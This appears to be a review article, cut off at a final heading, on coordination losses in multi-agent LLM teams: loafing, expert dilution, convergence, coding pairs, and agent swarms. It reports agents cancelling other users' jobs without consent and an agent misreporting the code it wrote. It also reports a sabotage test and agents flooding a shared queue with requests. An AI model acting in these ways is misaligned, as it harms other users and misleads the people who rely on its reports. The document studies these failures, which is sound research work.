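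When Yadav and colleagues doubled the number of agents to twenty, the share of requests that agents answered fell for all eight models. The drop probably comes from how the rate was calculated rather than from social loafing, because it was almost exactly 15 per cent for each model and the same for the scripted team, which answers every request by design.

o3 improved most when agents earned a bonus worth a tenth of a task's value for each piece they sent. The bonus raised its output from 34 tasks to 100, while spelling out the best policy (request, send, submit) raised it to 63. GPT-5 mini completed more tasks with the explicit policy (157) than with the bonus (137). Even with the bonus, o3 completed only half as many tasks as the scripted team.

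Across the eight models, the correlation between general capability and output was 0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero, although the paper's title suggests that stronger models cooperate less. The contrast between o3 and o3-mini is only one comparison, and the two best teams used strong models. All eight models date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

### Teams that outvote their experts

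Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, studied whether teams use their best member's knowledge. Four agents gave individual answers, discussed the problem for four rounds and then voted. In one task, borrowed from psychology, they ranked 15 items by their value for survival after a crash landing on the Moon. One agent, the expert, received NASA's reasoning about each item. The team's error was the total number of places by which its ranking differed from NASA's.

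The team's error was 79 per cent larger than the expert's alone. When the researchers told the team who the expert was, using prompts optimised to encourage deference, the error was 82 per cent larger. On a similar task about a yacht fire, the figures were 56 per cent without naming the expert and 59 per cent with. The margins of error were wide, and naming the expert made no detectable difference on either task. Naming the experts helped most on a student election task, where several agents each knew a different part of the answer. It cut the excess error there from 66 to 17 per cent.

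Pappu and colleagues cite earlier research in which human groups performed as well as their expert once they knew who the expert was. The agents tended to treat the expert's view as one opinion among several. In one discussion of the Moon task, the expert refused to move a portable heater up the list, explaining that spacesuits already control temperature. A non-expert acknowledged the argument but proposed eighth place as a compromise.

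A language model sorted the turns in these conversations into types of behaviour. On the Moon and election tasks, teams whose non-experts proposed more compromises did worse (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69 with the size of the loss), while teams whose non-experts deferred more did better. Losses also tended to be larger when experts made concessions. The yacht task showed the same tendencies, but too weakly to rule out chance.

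Losses also grew with team size. If every member's opinion has equal weight, the expert's share of the influence falls from half in a pair to an eighth in a team of eight. The psychology tasks used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models that stronger ones replaced long ago.

Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of different and mostly stronger models on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

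| Benchmark | Team | Team, expert named | Best single model | At least one member correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (exam questions) | 86 | 86 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 76 | 83 | 78 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 51 | 60 | 52 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 28 | 36 | 29 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 63 | 75 | 73.5 | 79 |

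The paper's headline loss of 41.1 per cent comes from Humanity's Last Exam, where the team scored 28 per cent but could have scored 47.5 per cent by choosing a correct member whenever there was one. The higher score is Steiner's potential for a disjunctive task, and the loss is real in that sense. But the abstract gives the impression that teams lost this much even when they knew who the expert was. With the expert named, the team scored 36 per cent, and the loss was 24 per cent.

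To reach the full potential, a team would also have to recognise lucky guesses. If four agents guess independently on a question with four options, at least one is right 68 per cent of the time, but the team has no way to tell which. The unaided team scored slightly below its best single model on four benchmarks and 10.5 points below it on mathematics. When the researchers named the expert for each question, the team matched or beat that model on every benchmark except MMLU Pro, where it was half a point behind. The researchers used the correct answers to identify the experts, which a developer could rarely do.

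Compromising may help protect a team from sabotage. Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, and the team's result barely changed. They suggest that discussion dilutes a saboteur's influence just as it dilutes an expert's. No other member had special knowledge, so the test doesn't show how well a team with an expert would resist sabotage. Pappu and colleagues hypothesize that agents compromise because they are trained to be helpful and agreeable, but did not compare such models with versions that lack this training.

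### Copies that make the same choice

Compromise requires agents to hear one another's opinions, but copies of a model can make identical choices without communicating. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time to build a game together, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in a shared code repository) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

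According to Anthropic, agents differ only in their model, context and surrounding software. When all three are the same or similar, agents act alike even if they have a huge range of options. Human crowds sometimes act alike too, but people bring different memories and habits to the same situation, so some will usually do something else.

This variety is useful when people need to avoid making the same choice. Suppose 30 workers each have to choose one of 30 time slots without talking. They fill about 19 slots on average if they choose at random, but only one if they all reason identically and pick the first slot. Copies of a model could in principle choose at random too, but they would have to recognise that the other copies have the same first idea.

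In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that submitted requests up to 30 times per second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or one for every 20,500 requests. One agent doing this would be a nuisance, but because all of them did it, the queue became almost useless.

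Communication does not always stop agents from making the same choices. When Anthropic asked agents who could communicate to each create something impressive, more than half built either ray tracers (programs that compute images by following rays of light) or compilers that can compile their own code. They then ran into similar failures. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, all the agents settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which lowered everyone's score.

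An orchestrator can prevent some of this by giving each worker a different name, slot or section of code, but it cannot easily keep workers from making the same mistake on different parts of a project.

### How group size changes what agents agree on

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied how agents come to agree when none is in charge. In each step of their game, two agents from a larger group each choose one of two words. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Agents remember only their own recent encounters, and nobody asks them to agree as a group, but the group usually ends up using one word.

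Groups did not always settle on the word that individual agents preferred. Llama 3.1 agents with no history preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Agents based on four different models had nearly identical leanings between "her" and "his", yet groups converged on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with the other two. You can't tell from an agent's first choice how it will react to a run of successes and failures. If it gives up one word slightly more readily than the other, repeated encounters can turn that small difference into a consensus.

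Larger groups were also more predictable. A word that gets ahead by luck can spread to everyone in a small group within a few rounds, but in a large group luck averages out and the agents settle on the same word every time. Groups of GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63 per cent of runs at the smallest of four group sizes, and in 72, 98 and 100 per cent at the three larger sizes. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

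Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to choose each word for every possible memory, then used these probabilities to simulate groups of such sizes. The simulations closely matched runs with the models themselves. Choosing between two words is far simpler than writing software, so the exact sizes will not apply there. But a developer who tests a team of four agents and then deploys forty could get an outcome that the small team rarely produced.

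*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how likely an agent was to adopt an opinion, depending on how many others already held it. As groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, the majority's influence stayed about the same or increased slightly, while the agents' own bias towards one opinion tended to weaken.

### Separate agents for separate users

Agents that work for different people have a further reason to hold back, because each has its own user to serve. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served all the users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The four settings were researchers sharing a token budget too small for all their jobs, programmers sharing a limited number of machines for testing and merging their code before a deadline, urgent patients at a fully booked clinic, and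 group orders and bookings.

Separate agents did worse in every setting. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, followed by those for Claude Sonnet 5. The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible, and the third shows how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one:

| | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that can communicate | Separate agents with a fix |
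|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% | Better than one agent with 4 or 8 users |
| Merging code | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% | 97%, 97% |
| Clinic | 84.3%, 74.2% | 70.5%, 65.3% | 95.3%, 91.8% |

The token budget produced the pattern most like social loafing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen, so the average number of active agents fell from 2.6 to 1.6. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82 to 25 per cent, but the average number of active agents rose slightly, from 3.3 to 4. The teams of different sizes faced different scenarios, so size may not explain all of the decline.

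Paliskara and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. That differs from loafing to save effort, and a different remedy worked. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the results at every team size, even when the lead could only give advice. When they also told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams with four or eight users did better than the single agent.

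Some agents imposed priorities without a lead. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, but Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. An agent that respects other users' work may therefore look less productive, although most users would probably prefer it.

Restraint also hurt the clinic teams. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent had to move somebody's routine appointment. Opus 5 agents often booked the patient for a later day instead, and Sonnet 5 agents often offered a waiting list or self-care advice. Opus 5 teams usually had the information they needed, even when they failed. When patients' details arrived over several calls, at least one agent eventually had all the relevant facts in 80 per cent of the cases the team missed. Opus 5 teams did better when agents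 could not message each other and relied on shared patient notes, succeeding 81 per cent of the time compared with 69.5 per cent.

The fix for the clinic was to instruct agents to book urgent patients for the same day, act on information from relatives who called, and finish the booking before ending the call. Teams given these instructions beat a single agent without them, so the comparison doesn't show that a team would beat a single agent given the same instructions.

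In the group orders, one user made a particular request, such as for only a side dish. The single agent followed it about twice as often as the teams did. The request reached the agent that placed the order in at least 94 per cent of team runs that ended in an order. But in a third to a half of runs, depending on the model, that agent placed the order before the message had entered its context.

Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed orders with software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73 per cent of these runs, compared with 46 per cent when the researchers reran the orders without changes. For Sonnet 5 the figures were 62 and 30 per cent. Letting only a lead place the order worked no better than rerunning without changes, probably because a lead can also check out before reading its messages.

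## Why do parts built in parallel fail to fit together?

A team can fail even when every worker completes its own part correctly, because the parts may not work together. Integration loss is the value the team loses as a result.

### Hours and minutes

Suppose the tennis club's program stores the length of each booking in hours. The storage worker changes this to minutes and updates all the existing code that uses the length. Meanwhile, the rules worker starts from the old code and adds a rule that rejects any booking with a length greater than 2.

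| | Storage worker's copy | Rules worker's copy | Merged program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored length of a one-hour booking | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Rule | None yet | Reject if length > 2 | Reject if length > 2 |
| Result | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |

Each worker's tests pass on its own copy of the code. The workers edited different files, so Git, the software that combines their changes, gives no warning. But the merged program rejects every booking longer than two minutes.

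Running both sets of tests on the merged program might not reveal the problem. If the storage tests check only that a length of 90 is saved as 90, and the rules tests supply lengths of 1 and 3 directly to the rule, all the tests still pass. To reveal the problem, a test has to make a booking through the whole program.

Git misses the problem because it compares text. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts using Static Analysis* (2023) explains that line-based merge tools report a conflict when two versions change the same or consecutive lines. These textual conflicts may be trivial, as when two agents indent the same line differently. A semantic conflict occurs when changes that are correct independently cause unintended behaviour once combined. Either kind of conflict can occur without the other.

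Human programmers have the same problem. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (Da Silva, Borba and colleagues, 2023) describes an example, inspired by a real Java project, in which a function for cleaning text removed extra spaces twice. Two developers noticed the redundancy, and each deleted a different call. A test for extra spaces passes on the original program and on each developer's version, but fails on the merged version because both calls are gone.

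Da Silva and colleagues built a tool that automatically generates tests to look for this pattern. At its best, it found only 9 of the 28 conflicts in a collection of merges from open-source projects, though it raised few false alarms.

### Thompson's three kinds of interdependence

In *Organizations in Action* (1967), the organisation theorist James Thompson distinguished three ways in which parts of a job can depend on one another. Ju (2026), in *When Coordination Is Avoidable*, summarises what each demands of a team:

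| Interdependence | Example from the tennis program | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled: each part contributes separately to the result | Three workers translate the web page into three languages | Common rules, such as a file format |
| Sequential: one worker's output is another's input | The page worker needs the finished list of stored fields | A plan and a schedule |
| Reciprocal: each worker's output affects the other's work | The storage and page workers both keep changing how the program represents a booking | Mutual adjustment while the work is under way |

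Mutual adjustment takes the most effort. Thompson observed that most work is pooled or sequential, and that reciprocal interdependence occurs mainly at critical points where parts come together.

Under these categories, the finance questions in Kim and colleagues' benchmarks are largely pooled, while crafting in Minecraft is sequential. Steiner's task types could not separate the two.

A schedule would have prevented the mix-up between hours and minutes. If the storage worker had merged its change first and the rules worker had started from the updated code, the rules worker could have seen that lengths were in minutes. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) proposes such a schedule for programming teams. Agents that run at the same time get separate areas of code, and an agent that changes an interface merges its work before the agents that use the interface merge theirs.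 This helps only if the planner describes the areas accurately and the agents stay within them. A schedule made beforehand also won't cover a change that the storage worker decides on halfway through the job, such as switching to minutes.

### When can a team skip coordination?

Ju argues that a team needs coordination for correctness only where new information can overturn earlier conclusions. Ju builds on the CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity"), a result about when networked computers can work without waiting for one another.

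A task is monotonic if further work never forces the team to withdraw a valid result. More formally, let H be what has happened so far and H′ any continuation of it. For every outcome o that is valid after H, there must be an outcome o′ that is valid after H′ and satisfies

o ≤ o′

where ≤ means that o′ keeps or refines what o established. A search for bugs is monotonic because finding a second bug doesn't make the first one disappear. Sharing a budget of 100 is not. One agent's request for 60 is valid until another agent also requests 60.

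On this account, pooled work is monotonic. Sequential work is too, as long as results arrive in the right order and later steps don't force changes to earlier ones. Reciprocal work may or may not be monotonic. A reviewer who only adds comments to a report doesn't change its conclusions, but one who can reject a section may invalidate everything that relied on it.

The rules worker correctly concluded from the old code that 2 meant two hours, but the change from hours to minutes made that wrong. The storage worker could have avoided this by adding a second field for minutes and continuing to fill the old one in hours. The rule would then have worked whichever change merged first.

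Ju uses this criterion to estimate how much coordination is avoidable. Of 65 common business workflows, 48 (74 per cent) are monotonic, including 9 that need their steps in a fixed order. The other 17 all involve sharing a limited resource, such as money, staff or machine time. A language model rated 42 per cent of 13,417 tasks from a database of occupations as monotonic.

The avoidable share of spending is

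T = (1 − f)(c − 1)/c

where f is the share of tasks that need coordination and c is the cost of a coordinated task divided by its cost without coordination. In simulations with AI agents, c ranged from 2.3 to 4.4. This gives 42 to 57 per cent for the workflows and 24 to 32 per cent for the occupational tasks.

The paper's abstract describes these figures as shares of coordination spending, but the formula divides by all spending, including the work itself. Suppose 100 tasks cost 1 unit each without coordination and 3 units each with it. With coordination, all 100 cost 300 units in total, 200 of which pay for the coordination. If 74 tasks don't need it, the team can save 148 units, which is 49 per cent of its total spending but 74 per cent of its coordination spending. The avoidable share of coordination spending is 1 − f, whatever the value of c.

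The top of the range is also too high, because the ratio of 4.4 comes from a production-scheduling task that does need coordination. With the average ratio for each kind of task (about 2.9 for monotonic tasks and 3.5 for the others), the share of total spending is 46 per cent for the workflows and 24 per cent for the occupational tasks.

These are still upper bounds, as Ju emphasises, because they assume that an organisation coordinates every task equally. They also depend on how the work is divided. When Ju reclassified ten workflows under different but reasonable assumptions, three changed category. Two of those became monotonic because a shared pool of money or technicians was split in advance. But splitting the pool is itself coordination, so the need to coordinate had only moved to the planning stage. The language model's labels closely matched Ju's on the 65 workflows, which shows that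 the criterion can be applied consistently but not that the labels are right.

In the simulations, agents without coordination failed every run of four tasks with a shared limit, such as a total budget of $50 million. On six monotonic tasks, they succeeded in 60 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the task and model. The shared limits were explicit, so a program could check them by adding up numbers. It is much easier to overlook a detail such as the unit in which one worker's code stores a length. Ju warns that the most dangerous tasks look monotonic but contain an unstated requirement for consistency, and expects software engineering to have a different share of monotonic tasks. The estimates are therefore weak evidence of how much coordination a programming team could skip.

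The theorem is also of limited help to a team that does need coordination. According to *Complete CALM* (2026), earlier results showed only that a non-monotonic program needs coordination somewhere, not where the coordination belongs or what it must achieve.

### Pairs of coding agents

Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, measured how well pairs of agents combine their code. The benchmark's 652 tasks come from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents start from the same code and add different features, such as two new options for the same function. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, and the researchers wrote a joint solution to confirm that they can coexist.

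Each agent worked on its own copy, saw only its own feature and could take up to 100 actions. The agents could message each other at any time but could not see each other's code. Software then merged their changes and ran the tests for both features. In the comparison condition, one agent wrote both features. The table shows how often both sets of tests passed:

| Model | One agent | Pair | Relative loss |
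|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3 Coder (30B) | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3 Instruct (30B) | 6% | 5% | 27% |

Across all five models, single agents completed 1,039 tasks and pairs completed 558, a loss of 46 per cent. The abstract gives an average loss of 30 per cent, which is lower than the paper's own counts imply. Part of the loss comes from divided information, since the single agent was given both features from the start.

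In a small test with more agents, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 with three and 30.0 with four. Some decline would be inevitable if each extra agent added another feature that had to work. The two-agent result implies that each feature works about 83 per cent of the time, which would give 57 per cent success for three features and 47 per cent for four. The actual rates were lower, so the parts probably also became harder to combine.

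Results in a later version of the paper, presented at a conference in October 2026, make it less likely that the tasks are too hard to divide. Pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three in ten. Khatua and colleagues also found that pairs of the best models failed about half the time even on tasks where each agent could write its own feature alone.

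However, *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as broken. If those tasks were impossible to pass, GPT-5's success rates on the rest would be 67 per cent alone and 39 per cent in pairs. Both rates would be much higher than on the full set, but the relative loss would be the same.

Pairs can also do better than these models did. They solved 79 per cent of the remaining tasks when Du and colleagues used a system that turns lessons from past conflicts into rules enforced by software. In a comparison on 47 tasks, the pair solved 28 and a single agent running the same model solved 26. A two-task difference doesn't show that the pair was better, but the pair no longer did much worse than the single agent.

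### Agreeing where to edit but not what to write

Messages made almost no difference to whether pairs succeeded, although Claude agents spent 20 per cent of their actions on them. Messages did help agents avoid textual conflicts. With an ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs succeeded 14 per cent of the time without messages and 20 per cent with them. When software resolved simple textual conflicts automatically, pairs succeeded 28 per cent of the time with or without messages.

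Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing spatial coordination (agreeing on where to edit) from semantic coordination (agreeing on what the code should do). In one task, two agents had to extend a function that groups items, for example users by city. One had to add an option, off by default, to treat "CA" and "ca" as different values. The other had to add an option to reverse the order of the groups.

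The agents exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. To avoid a textual conflict, the second agent put both options in its version of the function. It then reported that the first option was on by default, and neither agent noticed the mistake. One sentence stating the correct default and asking the partner to copy it exactly could have prevented the failure.

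The researchers read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause:

- In 42 per cent, an agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if that work did not exist.
- In 32 per cent, an agent did not do what it had promised.
- In 26 per cent, the agents failed to exchange the necessary information, for example because one left a direct question unanswered.

With only 50 runs, each share has a margin of error of 12 to 14 percentage points, so the order of the causes is uncertain. But roughly three quarters of these failures happened even though an agent had stated its plan or made a promise, so sending more messages would probably not have prevented them.

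In one run, an agent said it would add two settings to a component and later reported that it had, but the merged code contained only one of them. In another, an agent rewrote a class from scratch and predicted that the changes would merge cleanly. Git reported no conflicts, but the functions its partner had added were missing from the result.

*AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes an exchange between two agents. The first warned the second not to include the first agent's code in its version. The second replied that it would add the complete section, including that code. The merged program kept the second agent's copy, which contained an error, and the tests failed. Zhu told the institute that agents' fluency often hid such failures instead of resolving them.

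These agents had to trust messages about code they couldn't see, whereas two developers who share a repository could normally look at each other's branches. Khatua and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this need for trust conflicts with training that teaches models to distrust claims they can't verify. They propose remedies that make promises checkable, such as having an agent paste the exact first line of a function into its message. Access to shared code may not be enough, because the later version of the paper reports that agents also have trouble using version control to coordinate.

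### Does a high merge rate show coordination?

In tests of five models, Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game. The agents proposed changes through pull requests, which are requests to merge a branch into the main version of the code. Anthropic recorded what fraction of these requests had been merged after 12 hours.

The fraction fell as groups grew, most steeply for the two oldest models. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Claude Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few were ever closed. The agents worked on the same files, their changes often conflicted, and they abandoned the conflicting requests. Newer models merged most of their pull requests.

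Anthropic also measured code sharing, which shows how far agents work on the same files. If an agent wrote a fraction w of a file, others wrote 1 − w of it. The agent's score is the average of 1 − w over all the files it worked on, weighted by w:

code sharing = Σ w(1 − w) / Σ w

An agent that wrote all of one file and 20 per cent of another scores (0 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 1.2 ≈ 0.13. An agent that edits only its own files scores 0, and one that makes only small additions to other agents' files scores close to 1.

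For Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, the median agent wrote nearly all of each file it worked on. Anthropic concludes that these models solved the problem of conflicts "only by hardly working together at all". Claude Sonnet 5 was the exception, merging a large share of its pull requests while sharing relatively more code.

A high merge rate therefore shows mainly that agents avoided textual conflicts. They can do this by coordinating well or by staying out of one another's files. The code-sharing score helps distinguish these explanations, but it misses dependencies between files. The two workers on the tennis program would have a perfect merge rate and a code-sharing score of zero, and their program would reject nearly every booking.

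Low code sharing isn't necessarily a fault, either. Programmers often divide a system into modules with separate owners so that they need to agree only on how the modules connect. The score can be just as low for such a design as for a collection of unrelated files. It is also the median across agents, so it might barely change if 5 agents out of 80 connected everyone else's work.

In experiments by Du and colleagues, a single agent had the highest share of its changes accepted, at 86 per cent, but completed the smallest share of the required sets of features, at 8 per cent. A team of eight agents with enforced rules had 81 per cent of its changes accepted and completed 20 per cent of the sets, using about twice as many tokens.

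Every model produced poor games, so the games' quality doesn't show whether the newer models coordinated well. A better test would count how many computer-checkable requirements the merged program meets. Developers could then have one agent change something that others rely on, such as a unit of time, and see whether the other agents update their code.

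## Which ways of organising agents reduce the loss?

Telling agents to coordinate by message often isn't enough, as the pairs of coding agents showed. Developers can also prevent some disagreements by changing who makes which decisions and what the software allows. Cursor, which sells AI programming tools, has published the most detailed comparison of such changes. It runs large teams of agents, which it calls swarms.

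Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, describes how Cursor had an old and a new version of its swarm each write SQLite, a widely used database program, from scratch in the programming language Rust in 2026. The agents had SQLite's 835-page manual but no source code, tests or internet access. Cursor then graded each program on millions of database queries with known answers, and did not tell the agents about this test beforehand. It repeated the comparison with four combinations of models, giving both swarms the same models and time limit each time.

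### Planners and workers

The new swarm is organised as a tree. A planner splits the goal into pieces and delegates them, either to workers or to further planners that split them again. The number of levels depends on the task. Only workers write code, and they do no planning. For the tennis club, the top planner might give the booking system to one planner and the website to another, and the booking planner would then assign storage and rules to two workers.

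Lin suspects that arranging agents in a tree helps mainly by saving room in their context windows, and less by letting them work in parallel. A single agent on a long job has to keep both the overall goal and the details of the current step in its context, and it tends either to forget the goal or to do the step badly. Cursor did not test this explanation separately. Each extra level of the tree also adds a handoff at which instructions can lose detail.

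### Cursor's remedies

Two planners that don't know about each other may build the same component in different ways. Cursor now prompts planners to make design decisions themselves and to check that no two branches below them have to make the same decision. In the tennis program, the planner above the storage and rules workers would decide, before either started, that bookings are measured in minutes.

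Planners that know about each other can still disagree and keep reversing each other's changes, so agents record decisions in shared design documents. Code that depends on a decision contains a reference to its document, and the compiler checks that reference. If two planners record contradictory decisions, another agent reconciles the documents, and the references identify the code that has to change.

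When two workers changed the same file, the one that had to merge the changes usually overwrote the other's work or discarded its own. An agent that wrote neither change now merges them.

Some files receive so many small additions that they become slow to merge and constantly cause conflicts, and no agent is responsible for keeping them short. Workers can now flag such a file, and the system then blocks new changes to it until another agent has split it into smaller ones.

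Agents also avoided changing core code even when it needed to change, which Lin attributes to learning from projects with people in charge. Cursor now lets an agent change core code outside its assignment if it leaves a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the old version stops compiling, so the agents working on that code see an error, find the comment and adapt.

Letting workers make changes that break other code helps only when those changes cause an error. If the tennis program stores the length of a booking as a plain number and the storage worker switches from hours to minutes, the rule that rejects lengths above 2 still compiles, but it now rejects any booking longer than 2 minutes. To cause an error, the storage worker would have to define minutes as a separate type, so that comparing them with the plain number 2 fails to compile.

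Finally, several agents can each review the work from a different angle. Cursor tried reviewers that saw a worker's full transcript, only its output, or only the finished code, and some that ran on different models. No reviewer caught everything, but reviewers that miss different errors catch more together. Three reviewers that each miss 30 per cent of errors independently will together miss only 2.7 per cent, but if they all miss the same errors, the second and third add nothing. Lin suspects these reviews contributed a lot to quality, at a much lower cost than the work they checked.

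Cursor also replaced Git with its own version control system and gave the agents a shared folder of advice that every new agent reads when it starts. The agents decide what goes into the folder, up to a length limit.

### Old swarm against new

The new swarm scored higher in all four combinations of models:

| Measure | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Score at the four-hour cutoff, lowest to highest | 11–77% | 73–85% |
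| Merge conflicts, Grok 4.5 | Over 70,000 in under two hours | Fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the worst file, Grok 4.5 | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages of code, Grok 4.5 | 54 | 9 |
| Lines of code, Fable 5 planning for Composer 2.5 workers | 64,305 | 9,908 |
| Lines of code, Opus 4.8 planning for Composer 2.5 workers | 19,013 | 4,645 |

Cursor paused the old Grok 4.5 swarm before the two-hour mark because its conflicts were accelerating. Three of its 54 packages were for SQL, the database query language, which suggests planners had duplicated each other's work. All the new swarms eventually passed the whole test. The old swarm with Fable 5 as planner did too, but it needed more than six times as much code. A strong model can apparently achieve the same final score despite poor organisation, while leaving a program that is much harder to maintain.

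The conflict figures also suggest that stopping agents from doing unnecessary or contradictory work probably mattered more than better merging. The old Grok swarm made 68,000 commits (saved sets of changes), with about one conflict per commit. The new swarm made commits at about a seventieth of that pace, or roughly 1,000 in two hours. If it kept that pace for all four hours, it had fewer than one conflict for every two commits. Conflicts per hour therefore fell at least 140-fold. A factor of 70 came from making fewer commits, and only a factor of two or so came from fewer conflicts per commit. Better merging can't explain most of that fall.

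Cursor's own version control system probably mattered little in this run. Lin says it handles peaks of about 1,000 commits per second, but the new Grok swarm made only about 1,000 commits in two hours.

Cursor changed all these things at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of any one of them. It also appears to have run each combination only once per version, and it chose a job on which the old swarm was already known to struggle, which made an improvement more likely. Cursor also has an interest in the result because it sells the product. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain such large differences in conflicts and code size.

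The comparison also gives little evidence on whether a swarm beats a single agent, because Cursor ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 alone on the same job but graded those runs only informally. The new swarm wastes less than the old one, but its remaining process loss is unknown.

### A proof written by dozens of agents

Anthropic has used large teams of agents to formalise a mathematical proof. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, September 2026) presents the first complete version that a computer can check, written in Lean, a programming language for proofs.

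Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems. The researcher Tianyi Peng occasionally told them what to prioritise, for example to "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon", but people wrote none of the mathematics.

In several earlier attempts that failed, the agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) reports that they also duplicated work. The project succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and colleagues at Columbia University had designed for such projects. This comparison covers only one project before and after the switch, so other changes may have helped too.

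*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains how the platform divides a proof. Suppose a theorem follows from three smaller statements, or lemmas. An agent proves the theorem assuming the lemmas, and Lean checks the proof. Each lemma then becomes an open task that any agent can take and, in the same way, split further. When agents have proved all three lemmas, the platform automatically marks the theorem as proved.

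The platform stores these links as a graph. An agent can search the graph for unproved statements that are ready to work on, so it doesn't need to remember the whole project. An agent working on one lemma also doesn't need to download or compile the theorem that uses it. This avoids the delays that arise when agents edit shared files, where changing one file can force Lean to recheck everything that depends on it, and changes then have to wait in a queue for merging.

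### Why proofs suit parallel work

In programs, integration losses arise when one part relies on an unstated assumption about another. In a Lean proof, a lemma's statement contains everything the larger proof needs from the lemma, and Lean has already checked that the larger proof works if the statement is true, so any valid proof of the lemma will fit, whoever writes it.

Prove2Me also prevents agents from editing a statement after submitting it. In Ju's terms the work is monotonic, because proving one lemma never invalidates the proof of another. On such a platform, the storage worker would have had to submit a new statement to switch from hours to minutes, and nothing that relied on the old one would have changed. A fantasy game has no comparable check, which may be one reason Anthropic's game-building swarms did badly under every structure it tried.

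Anthropic has observed that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other like tools, with well-defined inputs and outputs, and have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers. A lemma fits the tool pattern unusually well, since its statement is the input and a proof that Lean accepts is the output.

Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended, so Chen and colleagues have people check the main theorem, its definitions and a list of milestones before the work begins. The milestones also stop agents from writing the same lemma in incompatible forms, which would prevent proofs built on one version from using the other. Agents can add other lemmas without human review, because a badly chosen lemma can waste effort but can't make Lean accept a false theorem.

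Trying to prove a false statement can waste a lot of work, so agents in the Fermat project usually checked that a statement was true first. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the project, describes a lemma that passed one agent's review on the last day. Before anyone tried to prove it, another agent calculated a case that the first had only argued about and found a counterexample.

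The project also had to be checked as a whole, because Prove2Me compiles each proof separately and assumes the lemmas that the proof uses. Two lemmas whose proofs assumed each other would both pass, even though neither had been established. After the platform marked the theorem as proved, Anthropic therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems and then built them as a single project.

Working in isolation also led the agents to duplicate work. When Anthropic asked Claude to assess the finished proof, Claude reported that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files were exact copies of material elsewhere in the project. That is about 2.6 million of the 13 million lines, roughly the size of Mathlib, the main public library of mathematics in Lean. One basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. The agents avoided integration losses partly by doing the same work many times, which is acceptable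 for a proof that only has to be correct but less so for software that people have to maintain.

Small teams can also complete large projects this way. Chen and colleagues report that six agents on two consumer subscriptions, which cost about $400 in total, formalised a textbook in 151,000 lines over 13 days. In an earlier project by another group, 30,000 agents wrote 130,000 lines in a week for about $100,000. The comparison exaggerates the saving, because the earlier figure is the metered price of the tokens, while subscriptions charge a flat rate. The newer agents also used stronger models, and Chen and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of these models from that of the platform using their data.

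### One lead and 999 helpers

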